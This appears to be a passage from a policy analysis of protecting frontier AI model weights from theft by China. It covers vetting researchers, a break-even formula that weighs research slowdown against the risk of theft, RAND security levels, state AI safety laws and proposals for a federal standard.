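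The real balance could be better or worse, because nobody knows how many informants the labs employ. A nationality ban would also miss people of other nationalities whom China had bribed or blackmailed. It probably wouldn't have stopped the Mercor or OpenAI breaches either. Hackers, not employees, took the data from Mercor, and Toner describes the OpenAI breach as the work of an outside attacker.

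Ding's history suggests that checks on individuals would have to continue after hiring. He had lived in the United States since 2010 and became a permanent resident in 2021, so a rule that admitted permanent residents would not have excluded him in 2022. He had worked at Google for three years before he began copying files, around the time a Chinese company was trying to recruit him. A check on his first day might have found nothing. Regular checks on outside business interests would have been more likely to catch him, as would software that detected the uploads.

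*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for vetting adapted to sensitive AI work, as one of several measures that need cooperation between labs and the government. The paper draws on interviews and a workshop with leaders from industry, government and civil society. The participants did not rate vetting among their ten most important priorities, which include a national strategy to deter theft and better sharing of information about attacks.

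Lohn would address the dilemma by attracting and keeping more foreign researchers. He wants visa programs that help them stay, continued admission of foreign students, and a climate that makes them feel welcome. He says America has a good record of retaining such people, which deprives other countries of their talent. He also says American policies that repelled researchers helped China recruit them. He gives no figures for either claim, so we can't estimate from his testimony how many people stricter vetting would drive away.

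His approach carries a security risk, since researchers with family in China may be easier for Beijing to pressure. But rejecting those researchers still leaves America's lead in danger, because a researcher who moves to a Chinese lab gives it a whole career of work, while an informant at an American lab gives China only part of what they know. Unless informants are far more common than Dean assumes, a broad nationality limit would probably help China more than hurt it.

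Labs could reduce the conflict by applying the strictest checks to fewer people. If only 200 of a lab's 2,000 employees needed the details of the most important new methods, the other 1,800 could work under lighter rules. The lab could judge the 200 on their individual histories instead of their nationality. But if it in practice admitted only American-born staff to that group, its most ambitious foreign researchers would have a good reason to leave.

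## How much delay protection is worth

Opponents and supporters of stricter security both warn that America could lose months of its lead over China. Slower research under stricter security would certainly shorten the lead by a few months, while a theft might shorten it by more but may never happen. A government that cared only about its lead could compare the two losses in a single calculation.

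### A break-even formula

The calculation needs six quantities:

- **L** is the American lead in months, if nobody steals a model and security slows nobody down.
- **p** is the chance of a theft without the stricter measures.
- **q** is the chance of a theft with them.
- **f** is the share of the lead that a theft passes on to China.
- **s** is the fraction by which the measures slow American research.
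- **T** is the number of months the slowdown lasts. The chances p and q cover the same period.

Without the measures, America keeps L months if no theft happens and L(1 − f) if one does, which gives an expected lead of L(1 − pf). With the measures, American labs first lose sT months. A theft then takes the share f of what is left, with the lower chance q, so the expected lead is (L − sT)(1 − qf). Protection pays when the second figure is larger:

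(L − sT)(1 − qf) > L(1 − pf)

Dividing both sides by (1 − qf) and rearranging gives the condition:

**sT < L f (p − q) / (1 − qf)**

The right-hand side is the longest delay worth accepting. With illustrative values of L = 6, p = 0.5, q = 0.1, f = 0.6 and T = 12, the limit is 6 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.94, or about 1.5 months, which is equivalent to a slowdown of about 13% for a year. If a theft passed on only a fifth of the lead (f = 0.2), the limit would fall to about half a month, or 4%.

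Suppose the measures slow research by 10%. Without them, the country in this example has an even chance of keeping six months of lead or ending up with 2.4, an average of 4.2. With them, it has a 90% chance of keeping 4.8 months and a 10% chance of ending up with 1.9, an average of 4.5. The averages are close, but a government might care more about keeping a minimum lead. If it needs at least three months, the measures raise its chance of having that from 50% to 90%. If it thinks any lead under five months is worthless, it should reject them.

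The formula makes two simplifications that bias it in opposite directions. It counts every month of delay in full, although Chinese labs that copy American models would slow down too. In the earlier example, where copying supplies half their progress, a permanent 10% slowdown never reduces America's lead by more than 0.8 months, but the formula subtracts 1.2 months in the first year alone. The formula also ignores that a lead can grow back after a theft, so it may overstate the harm from theft.

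### Where the two camps differ

| Change to the illustrative case | Longest delay worth accepting | Slowdown over a year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 months | 13% |
| Lead of 8 months | 2.0 months | 17% |
| Theft passes on the whole lead (f = 1) | 2.7 months | 22% |
| Theft passes on a fifth of the lead (f = 0.2) | 0.5 months | 4% |
| Theft is unlikely anyway (p = 0.2) | 0.4 months | 3% |
| Measures barely help (q = 0.4) | 0.5 months | 4% |
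| Theft is likely either way (p = 0.9, q = 0.7) | 1.2 months | 10% |

Aschenbrenner presents a choice between 90% speed and losing everything, which amounts to setting p and f at 1 and q at 0. That gives the highest possible limit, the entire lead, so a six-month lead would justify a 50% slowdown for a year.

At the other extreme, the people Brundage calls security doomers in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* think that labs can't keep out a capable state, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. In the formula, they believe that q is close to p or that s is very large. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, disagrees with them but takes their reasons seriously. He says that a company could not tolerate a security measure that slowed its research by, say, 50%, but that most single measures would slow it far less.

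Better security can be worth some delay even if theft remains likely. Greenblatt, in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, expects China to steal important early models even from labs that have improved their protection, but he still values small improvements. In the last row of the table, cutting the chance of theft from 90% to 70% justifies four-fifths as much delay as cutting it from 50% to 10%, though the reduction is only half as large. This is because a country that will probably lose much of its lead anyway gives up less by delaying to improve security.

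Only L is based on systematic measurement, and changing it from six months to eight affects the answer less than most of the other disagreements do. Analysts can narrow down f by asking what the thief would use the model for and how many chips it has. The values of s, p and q are guesses. The 10% for q may be optimistic, because a lab that only just met Dean's standard would have about a 26% chance of losing its weights over a year of constant attempts by attackers of the matching grade. If q is 26%, the limit falls to about one month.

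A company doing the same calculation would accept less delay than the country. Brundage wrote in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. If L is two months, the limit falls to half a month. The company's f may also be close to zero, since a theft by China would not help its American rivals overtake it. This may help explain a decision described in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic's 2026 policy treats RAND's SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, partly because the company might fall behind if it acted alone.

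### If answers and people leak anyway

Some critics think guarding weights is futile because the technology will spread regardless. In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, Muffett expects protection to become less important as models improve. He compares protecting weights to failed attempts to control the Unix operating system's source code, the spread of cryptography, and the copying of music and films.

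These comparisons fit some AI assets better than others. A film studio has to give viewers the film, and a lab has to give customers a model's answers, but the lab doesn't have to give anyone the weights. Governments failed to stop encryption methods from spreading, but as Brundage points out, companies routinely protect private keys that billions of people rely on and that would be worth billions to a thief. He thinks weights can be guarded in a similar way because very few people need to handle them directly. Private keys show that a file can stay secret even after the method that uses it becomes public, though a model is harder to guard than a key because it has to run on thousands of chips.

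The objection is strongest if the leaks are substitutes for theft. If distillation and departing researchers would give China everything in an American model within weeks, the American lead would be close to zero whether or not anyone stole the weights, and almost no delay would be worth accepting to protect them. If the leaks give China only part of what it lacks, closing each channel preserves some months of the lead, and protecting the weights is still worth some delay.

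*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to calculate how much delay protection is worth. Its model concerns whether developers should publish their weights, but it applies to any capability that a rival can acquire by several independent routes. The rival gets the capability as soon as one route succeeds, so if each route has a constant chance of succeeding every month, the chances add up.

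Suppose Chinese labs would match a new American model in seven months on average through their own work, distillation and leaks combined, while theft alone would take 12 months on average. With all these routes open, the average delay is 1 / (1/7 + 1/12), or 4.4 months. Stopping theft would extend it to seven months, a gain of 2.6 months. But if the other routes took only two months, stopping theft would extend the delay from 1.7 months to two, a gain of about nine days. Stopping theft therefore adds much less delay when Chinese labs can catch up quickly by other routes.

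Delaying a theft can gain less time when the rival also needs other things to use the model, because it must wait for whichever takes longest. If a Chinese agency could steal a model in one month but needed three to assemble the chips to run it, delaying the theft by two months would gain America no time. Each month of delay beyond that would hold the agency back by a month.

For general-purpose models, the evidence favours additions. The measured lead of six to eight months is what remains after years of distillation, hiring and leaked research. Using it as L therefore already accounts for those leaks, and reducing f because of them would count them twice.

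Losing more methods would shrink the lead further, but probably not to nothing. IFP estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, which implies about 3.3 months for each doubling. If new methods halve the compute needed every eight months, six months of American secrets are worth three-quarters of a doubling, or about 2.4 months. If all of them leaked, a six-month lead would shrink to about 3.6 months, and the delay worth accepting to protect weights would fall from 1.5 months to 0.9. These figures are rough and assume that China had none of those methods already.

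Closing one channel makes it more important to close the others. If IFP is right that distillation halves the American lead, stopping distillation would eventually double L, and so double the delay worth accepting to protect weights. Leaked methods can also raise f, because a thief who understands how a model was built can adapt it sooner and build on it.

The case for guarding weights is clearest for unreleased models, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. Brundage expects distillation to fall short in other cases too, such as when an attacker needs the underlying model and not just an imitation of its answers. He also argues that the technology for protecting weights shouldn't be neglected just because some weights aren't worth protecting.

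### Cheap measures and the last steps to SL5

Security measures differ in how much they slow a lab down and how much they reduce the chance of theft. The following example keeps the six-month lead, f = 0.6 and the one-year period. The chances of theft and the slowdowns are again invented.

| Measures in place | Chance of theft | Total slowdown | Delay over a year | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
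| No new measures | 50% | 0% | 0 months | 4.2 months |
| Cheap measures | 35% | 1% | 0.1 months | 4.6 months |
| Cheap and moderate measures | 15% | 5% | 0.6 months | 4.9 months |
| Everything up to SL5 | 5% | 12% | 1.4 months | 4.4 months |

A government would do better to stop one step short of SL5. The last step removes ten percentage points of risk but adds more delay than all the earlier steps combined. SL5 is still better than the first row, at 4.4 months compared with 4.2, so a government that compared only those two rows would choose it. Someone who opposes SL5 because of the delay it adds should therefore still support the earlier steps.

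A formal model also shows that a defence can be worth buying even if it deters nobody. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a defender first decides how much to spend on finding and repairing flaws, and an attacker then decides whether an attack is worthwhile. Across 25,921 combinations of costs, the defender's best choice ranges from no extra spending to enough to deter the attacker altogether. In one case between these extremes, the attacker still attacks and succeeds a third of the time, but the expected time the system is compromised falls from 0.5 units to 0.2.

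The least burdensome measures are the easiest to justify. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say labs can probably start on the first three levels of protection for their methods now, whatever attackers they expect. To protect model weights, Brundage supports limits on what can leave a data center. But he thinks requiring everyone to have a security clearance could have a "potentially infinite" cost, because losing the labs' many foreign researchers could destroy the advantage the clearances were meant to protect.

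Nobody has measured what the last steps would cost. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the speaker guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and thought that commercial incentives might get some companies to SL4 but not to SL5. If the whole third came out of compute, labs would have two-thirds as much as before, which by IFP's figures would shorten their lead by about 1.9 months. That is more than the 1.5 months that the illustrative case allows, but less than the 2.7 months it would allow if a theft erased the whole lead. Budgets have grown a lot since 2024, so SL5 might now take a smaller share.

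The last steps look much better if Beijing makes theft a top priority, because SL4 is not meant to stop such an operation. Suppose a theft would erase the whole lead, and the chance of theft is 70% with the moderate measures and 30% with SL5. At the slowdowns in the table, SL5 would raise the expected lead from 1.6 months to 3.2. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for a situation close to this one, in which a lab is about to automate its own research.

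The same measure can also slow one lab much more than another. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) reports a concern that a start-up doing frontier research with fewer than 30 employees might have to stop all its work and assign everyone to security. Painter advises companies on their safety policies and is policy director at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A halt at one small lab matters to the country only if that lab is ahead of the others, so a national figure for s should depend mainly on the leading labs.

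Preparation can reduce the slowdown. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to labs' heads of security, suggests finding out which websites employees use before cutting off access, and downloading a copy of Wikipedia in advance. A lab could also let its engineers try a safer way of working with weights, then return to the old one while the security team fixes the problems they report. A lab that waited for an emergency would have to find these problems while its research was halted.

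AI may also make some controls less burdensome. Participants in the forum discussion *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically* suggest that a model could carry out tasks for employees who no longer have permission to do them directly. But one participant points out that employees dislike changing how they work, particularly at labs that are moving as fast as they can. Brundage wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing secure software and chips, so that each lab does not have to solve the same problems. If a government funded this work early, it would have to accept a smaller s later.

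### What a calculation about the lead leaves out

If a criminal group or North Korea steals a model, America's lead over China may not change. Preventing the theft would then have no value under the formula, though the theft would still be dangerous. The 2024 talk describes how the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code and the login details of 71,000 employees from Nvidia in 2022 purely by tricking people. The speaker's research group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry group, similarly warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that distillation can copy a model's core abilities without its safety measures.

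Correcting this omission would most strengthen the case for the cheaper measures, because they are enough to stop many criminals. A government that fears thefts by criminals should accept more delay than the formula allows, but it has to decide for itself how many months of lead it would give up to prevent them.

An intruder can sabotage a model as well as copy it, for example by planting harmful material in its training data. Dean forecasts that Chinese sabotage will slow the leading American lab by 5% by December 2027, and that American sabotage will slow China's main project by 40%, even though both will have tightened their security by then. These are guesses about a scenario in which the two countries attack each other's labs with increasingly capable AI. If a security measure slows research by 10% but prevents sabotage that would have slowed it by 5%, the net slowdown is only 5%.

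Very strict security may prevent a lab from offering its model to companies that need it to repair their software. Commey shows that withholding a model gives attackers an advantage if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In his main example, well-equipped attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43, but he chose these values for illustration. Even when attackers are faster, withholding the model may still be better because it also keeps the model from less capable attackers.

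**Automated research** could raise f, but it also makes delay more damaging. In the earlier example, AI triples the pace of American research. After half a year, the American lead is 19 months without a theft, but six months if China steals the model and has enough chips to double its own pace. The theft removes 13 of the 19 months, so f is about 0.7.

But American labs would now lose three months of progress for every month of delay. If the chance of theft during that half-year were 50% without the measures and 10% with them, the measures would be worthwhile as long as they slowed research by less than about 31%. Without automation, a seven-month lead and an f of 0.6 would put that limit at about 30% over the same half-year. Faster research alone therefore hardly changes the answer. China's supply of chips matters much more, because if China had enough to keep level with America after the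 theft, f would be 1 and the limit would rise to about 47%.

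## A security requirement that binds only American labs

David Sacks complained that President Biden had hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same. His complaint also applies to a security floor, a minimum standard of protection that every covered lab must meet, because Congress can impose one on OpenAI but not on DeepSeek. If American labs slow down to meet the floor and Chinese labs do not, the United States seems to lose part of the lead that the floor is meant to protect.

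How serious this objection is depends on what the rule is for. A rule meant to protect everyone works only if nearly everyone obeys it. Suppose American law forbids labs to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If a Chinese lab later publishes an equally capable model, a terrorist can use that one, and the American rule will only have delayed him until then. A rule meant to protect whoever obeys it works even if others don't obey it.

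### Who gains when a lab guards its model

American labs can largely protect their models from Chinese theft regardless of how secure Chinese labs are. If Chinese intelligence cannot copy Anthropic's weights, China has to do without the model, even if DeepSeek guards its own carelessly. Exempting Chinese labs from a security requirement therefore affects its drawbacks but hardly changes its benefits.

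How much one American lab's security helps depends partly on the other labs, because China needs to steal only one frontier model. Suppose three labs have equally good models, and each has a 50% chance of losing its weights to China within a year. China then has an 88% chance of getting at least one model. If one lab cuts its own risk to 10%, China's chance falls only to 78%. If all three labs do so, it falls to 27%. These figures assume the thefts are independent. In practice, a thief who fails at one lab can concentrate on another, so a lab acting alone might achieve even less.

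A lab that tightens security on its own accomplishes more if its model is clearly the best. Suppose China is seven months behind the leading American lab and five months behind the second. If China steals the second lab's model, it will still be two months behind the leader, so the leader's own security can protect only two months of its seven-month lead.

Google DeepMind (2025) made a similar point about its own security, calling the protection of frontier models a "collective-action problem" because one developer's measures are worth much less to society if others do not take them. The claim is still in version 3.1 of the company's policy on severe risks, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which describes its recommended security levels as "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them. The company's *Frontier Safety* page listed no newer version in late July.

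Taken literally, Google's statement supports the objection, since the entire field includes Chinese labs. But the framework is meant to prevent severe harm, such as a large cyberattack, and a victim is no better off if the attacker used a Chinese model. It doesn't address which country is ahead. A government that wants to keep China from catching up through theft can benefit from American security even if no Chinese lab improves its own.

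Leaving Chinese labs out of the requirement matters more when the thief is a criminal group. Criminals who cannot steal an American model can wait for a Chinese lab to publish one with similar abilities. For hacking abilities, the UK institute measured that wait at four to seven months. Once the Chinese model is published, guarding the American one against criminals achieves much less.

Google's framework also shows how labs can keep each other's security standards low. For a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. The company accepts that state attackers might want such a model, but thinks stronger protection would probably hold back innovation too much, partly because defenders could use AI too. It adds that its actual security may often exceed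 this level.

The framework lets Google accept a lower level if its protection matches or exceeds what other companies give to similar models. This is reasonable for one company, because strict security achieves little if a thief can get an equivalent model elsewhere. But if every lab had such a clause, each could cite the others' weak protection as a reason for its own. Google recommends SL4 for a model that could replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities at about the same cost, while emphasising that the whole field must adopt it. Anthropic also treats SL4 as a recommendation for the industry, and neither company promises to meet it alone.

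### What a common floor changes

A security requirement that applies to every American lab removes much of the disadvantage a careful lab has against its domestic rivals. Suppose a lab is two months ahead of its closest American rival and adopts measures that slow it by 10%. If the rival doesn't adopt them, it catches up after 20 months. If both labs adopt them and slow down equally, the first lab stays ahead.

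A security requirement on all American labs does not reduce how much ground the United States loses to China, and can increase it. If only the leading lab slows down, America's best model is delayed by at most two months, because a rival American lab then takes the lead. If every American lab slows down, the delay keeps growing, and China gains less than the full delay only to the extent that its labs depend on American models. The requirement therefore increases both the country's protection and the ground it loses to China. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the break-even calculation, as it would if all the labs had acted voluntarily.

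The burden would be unequal even among American companies. A lab that already met the standard would lose nothing, while a competitor far below it would have to catch up. Well-protected labs therefore have a commercial reason to support a minimum standard at about their own level. A standard close to what labs already do would cost little, but it would also prevent few thefts.

### What the law requires now

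Three states have passed laws that mention the security of model weights. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the laws' definitions and requirements as nearly identical and says that OpenAI supports them as the basis for a de facto national standard. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism".

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), was the model for the others. It makes large developers write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must include the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" against modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

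New York's amended RAISE Act contains the same clause, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois bill published by the Illinois General Assembly also contains it, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the final act covers unreleased weights.

| Rule | Status | What it requires | Penalty |
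|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers unreleased weights | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
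| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Open for companies to sign | Adopt a state-of-the-art safety and security framework | None under the code itself |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

None of the state clauses sets a security level. A lab that promised SL2 and achieved it would comply, while a lab that promised SL4 and reached only SL3 could be fined. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less. In California, a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the change with a justification within 30 days, and it may withhold details that would endanger its own security. The maximum fine of $1 million is small for these companies, at 0.2% of the revenue at which the duty begins.

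The clauses also do not mention algorithmic secrets or training data, which a spy might want. Neither the California law nor New York's list of definitions defines "unreleased", though the natural reading includes the weights of a model that customers can use online but cannot download.

The state reporting rules would not cover the kind of theft most relevant to competition with China. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. In both states, the theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If Chinese intelligence copied a model and quietly used it for research, the lab would not have to tell either state. A later catastrophe involving the model could trigger a report, but the United States might have lost its lead months earlier.

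Illinois requires audits that neither California nor New York does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes them as compliance audits, so they could reveal that a lab has not protected its weights as it promised. They would be less useful for judging whether the promised protection was strong enough.

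New York came close to requiring more. According to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the bill that the legislature first passed required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections. Under a rule like that, a court could find a lab's security inadequate even if the lab had kept every promise. In March 2026, the governor signed an amendment she had negotiated, which replaced this version with one close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the weights clause among the required parts of a lab's framework, along with the procedures for carrying the framework out.

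The European code should become stricter as security improves, because its signatories commit to a state-of-the-art framework. METR (2025), which compared the code with SB 53, interpreted the code as requiring the framework to also describe how the company will meet the code's separate commitments on reducing risks. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. "State of the art" is still hard to apply to protection against China, because no lab has reached SL5 and experts disagree about what would work.

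The White House accord is weaker as law than any of these measures because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump and six technology companies had signed the accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It could still influence how labs behave if the auditors test the labs' security and the boards act on the results.

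### Whether these laws apply to Chinese labs

On paper, the state laws can also bind foreign companies, because their definitions depend on training compute and revenue rather than nationality. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's law applies to frontier developers that make their models available in the state. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as covering models "developed, deployed, or operating" there. A Chinese company that offered a large enough model to New Yorkers could therefore fall under it.

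Chinese labs could reach the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. 20,000 Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their top speed would perform that many in about 145 days. But a developer that needed less compute for an equally good model could stay below the threshold. An American state would also struggle to inspect a data center in China or collect a fine from a company with no property in the United States.

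Even if the same rules were fully enforced on Chinese labs, they would cost a lab that publishes its weights less than they cost Anthropic or OpenAI, because it has to guard the weights only until publication. To equalize the costs, American officials would have to persuade Chinese labs to keep their weights secret, which would also prevent American companies from using them. As more Chinese labs keep their best models closed, they will have a commercial reason to pay for better security even if no law requires it.

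### Proposals for a federal standard

Lohn says the California and New York laws make "generic demands" for incident reporting and describe cyber defences only in the abstract. He wants the federal government to be more specific. To avoid overburdening small companies, he would use a size threshold, as SB 53 does, since a company with a large computing budget or $500 million in revenue can afford some security.

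The revenue threshold may be a poor guide to which labs need protection. A new company with rich investors could build an excellent model, use it only for its own research, and earn almost no revenue. The state laws would not require it to publish a security framework, though its model could be one of the most valuable to steal. The compute threshold is a better guide. At 40% of an H100's top speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A company that has spent that much on computing for one model can pay for basic protection of it.

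A federal standard would need requirements that an inspector can check. Gekker and colleagues give weight isolation as an example. Under a standard that required labs to "adequately protect" their weights, each lab would decide what was adequate, but an auditor could check whether a lab had the encryption, access controls and network separation that a more specific standard required. Congress could not simply copy RAND's levels into law. As Google DeepMind notes in its framework, RAND said that its detailed measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

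A law with fixed technical requirements would soon go out of date. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises SB 53 for this reason and wants a federal law to let agencies set and enforce standards. California's Department of Technology will review each year whether SB 53's definitions still cover the right companies and models, but it can only recommend changes. An agency with the power to write standards could react faster, though it could also impose measures that slow research more than Congress intended.

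If Congress cannot pass a law, Lohn suggests that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, might be able to order AI developers to adopt security measures, or at least to report breaches. The Transportation Security Administration has imposed cybersecurity directives on pipelines and railways under both the Biden and Trump administrations, and CISA has a comparable responsibility for the information technology sector.

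Lohn presents this only as a possibility. Congress gave the transport agency its own power to issue security directives, so CISA might need new legislation before it could do the same. He also describes CISA as short of staff after layoffs and disrupted by uncertain leadership and repeated government shutdowns. In that state, CISA could probably collect breach reports sooner than it could design and inspect SL4 protection at several labs.

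Mandatory reporting would be a good first requirement, even for people who worry about the race, because it would take little of the researchers' time and the government could learn from it which labs thieves had targeted and how. The rule should cover any theft of frontier weights, whether or not someone gets hurt, as well as serious failed attempts. Labs would be more likely to report fully if the government kept the reports confidential, as California and New York already do for safety incidents.

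Lohn's proposal would make protection a condition of public support. The government would not need to regulate labs that didn't want support, and for those that did, the support would offset part of the cost of security. But a company with enough money could decline it. If the labs with the weakest protection were also the least interested in federal support, the policy would strengthen the others and leave the weakest labs easy to steal from.

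Any standard would also have to allow time for construction and testing. Gekker and colleagues estimate that labs could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need government support. This is considerably slower than the SL5 Task Force's goal of having labs ready by 2028 or 2029. If the slower estimate is right, a law that required SL5 soon would force labs to either break it or stop work. A minimum standard introduced in phases could begin with measures that slow research only a little, then add SL4 protection for models that can hack or do research.

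### Gaps in an American floor

A state law that regulates an AI developer can apply to its weights wherever it stores them. But companies that only host someone else's model are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The law would therefore not cover a business like Fireworks AI, whose October breach reportedly exposed model weights, if it only runs models for customers. A federal standard could close this gap by making each lab responsible for how its suppliers protect its weights, or by covering large hosting companies directly.

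Overseas sites are a further difficulty because American inspectors and counterintelligence officers have less freedom to work there. Covino and Delaney point out that earlier proposed export rules would have required companies to secure models they stored or trained abroad. They urged the Trump administration to consider working with industry on similar requirements. Export law suits this purpose because it would let the government make good security a condition of supplying chips to foreign data centers that American regulators don't control.

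An American security requirement would not cover a French or Japanese developer with no business in the United States. How much this matters depends on how good the developer's models are. If China is seven months behind the American frontier, stealing a model from an allied lab that is six months behind would gain China only one month, while stealing from a lab one month behind could gain it six. The United States therefore has the most reason to seek a common standard with countries whose labs are close to the frontier, or where American labs keep copies of their best models.

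Allied governments could make a shared standard easier to enforce. Gekker and colleagues suggest working groups on security standards and intelligence sharing between allies. A foreign lab would also face less pressure to neglect security if its American competitors had to meet the same requirements. But agreement takes time, and the United States does not have to wait for it, because protecting the leading American models would already deny China the most valuable ones.

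A minimum standard for weight security cannot protect a model once its developer publishes the weights. If an American lab published the best model in the world, China could download it and would no longer need to steal a similar one from a lab that had paid for SL4. To prevent this, Congress would have to restrict publication as well as require protection against theft.

A limit on publishing open models would depend more on other countries adopting it too. Chinese companies already lead among open models, so forbidding an American company to publish a model no better than theirs would deny China little and might push customers towards Chinese models. A limit could protect the American lead only if it applied to models clearly better than anything Chinese labs had. Even then, policymakers would have to weigh the months of lead it protected against the benefits of open publication to researchers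 and businesses. Current proposals for a security floor leave that choice to developers, who have so far kept the most capable American models closed for commercial reasons.

Securing a model before publication still has some value. If a developer plans to publish a model in six months, a thief who takes it today gets it up to six months early. If publication is a week away, strictly protecting the weights would accomplish almost nothing, though the lab may still want to guard its unpublished methods. A sensible standard would therefore account for the planned publication date.

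### Public money and shared intelligence

China will not adopt an American security requirement, so Washington can reduce the disadvantage to American labs only by making security slow research less. Public money can help, especially when a company would otherwise have to pay for protection that mainly benefits the country. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in an American model to exploit in a war. The sabotage would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has too little reason to prevent it.

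Gekker and colleagues suggest direct funding, tax incentives and government contracts for labs that reach a verified security level. Under the group's timetable, labs can pay for SL3 and SL4 themselves, so subsidies at those levels might reward them for improvements they would have made anyway. The case for government support is stronger at SL5, which requires secure sites and counterintelligence that only a government can provide. The Department of Energy's laboratories already protect nuclear secrets and could supply some of the expertise.

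Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and auditing to labs and governments, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit if officials followed some of these recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers examine the paper for this reason. The conflict of interest is a reason to question how much testing the paper recommends, but it does not weaken the general argument that companies spend too little on protection that benefits everyone else.

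Government spending reduces delay most when it comes early and goes to tools and buildings that labs can use as soon as they need them. The small pilot sites that Nevo proposes could also be used in an emergency to house a model that turned out after training to be critical to protect. The lab could move that model there and continue its other work under lighter rules. This would not help with a model that needed strict protection during training, and the lab would have to protect the weights carefully during the move.

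Shared intelligence is cheaper and could begin much sooner. If the National Security Agency learns that Chinese hackers are exploiting a program, it can tell every lab to patch it, and researchers may notice only a short interruption. Covino and Delaney also propose a centre where AI companies would exchange warnings. They cite a Department of Energy program that already shares cyber threat information with electricity companies. Such warnings are useful to American labs whether or not Chinese labs receive similar help.

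The government could also test the labs' security by attacking them. Nevo wants the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to run quarterly exercises that use previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. Private testers cannot fully imitate a state's methods. The exercises would show whether a security requirement protects the labs, which a review of their documents cannot do. They would also give intelligence agencies deep access to private companies, so Congress would need to limit what the agencies could keep or use.

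Intelligence sharing requires people at the labs who can receive the warnings. Nevo wants faster security clearances for key staff, but many of the labs' researchers are foreign citizens who would probably not qualify. Gekker and colleagues therefore also want unclassified information about how foreign states target lab employees. Researchers who know what a recruitment attempt looks like can report one without a clearance.

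## Whether better security makes the race more or less dangerous

Both sides of the argument about security assume that a longer American lead is good. But a lead that China can't steal also changes how hard each country has reason to compete and how much risk it will take to get ahead.

### A bigger prize for both countries

If a rival can copy the winner's model within weeks, it matters little who wins the race. Strong security makes the winner's advantage last. Being ahead then matters more to both America and China, which gives both a reason to work faster and take fewer precautions.

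Under the illustrative values from the break-even calculation, whichever country is ahead has a six-month lead, a theft gives its rival 60% of that lead, and good security cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 10%. The leading country can then expect to keep 4.2 months of its lead without good security and 5.6 months with it. Each country's stake in the race is the lead it would have if it won plus the lead its rival would have if it lost.

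| Whose labs have good security | Expected American lead if America is ahead | Expected Chinese lead if China is ahead | Stake for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country's | 4.2 months | 4.2 months | 8.4 months |
| Only America's | 5.6 months | 4.2 months | 9.8 months |
| Both countries' | 5.6 months | 5.6 months | 11.3 months |

Better security at American labs alone raises the stakes by 17%, and it raises them for China as much as for America.

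Higher stakes speed up the race only if competitors can go faster. American labs already race each other for customers, and Chinese labs are short of chips. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), President Trump opposes a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who already thinks the winner takes everything is unlikely to push harder just because the expected lead has grown by 1.4 months. Higher stakes would probably have the most effect on a government deciding whether to start a national project, for instance if Beijing were considering moving most of China's chips to one lab.

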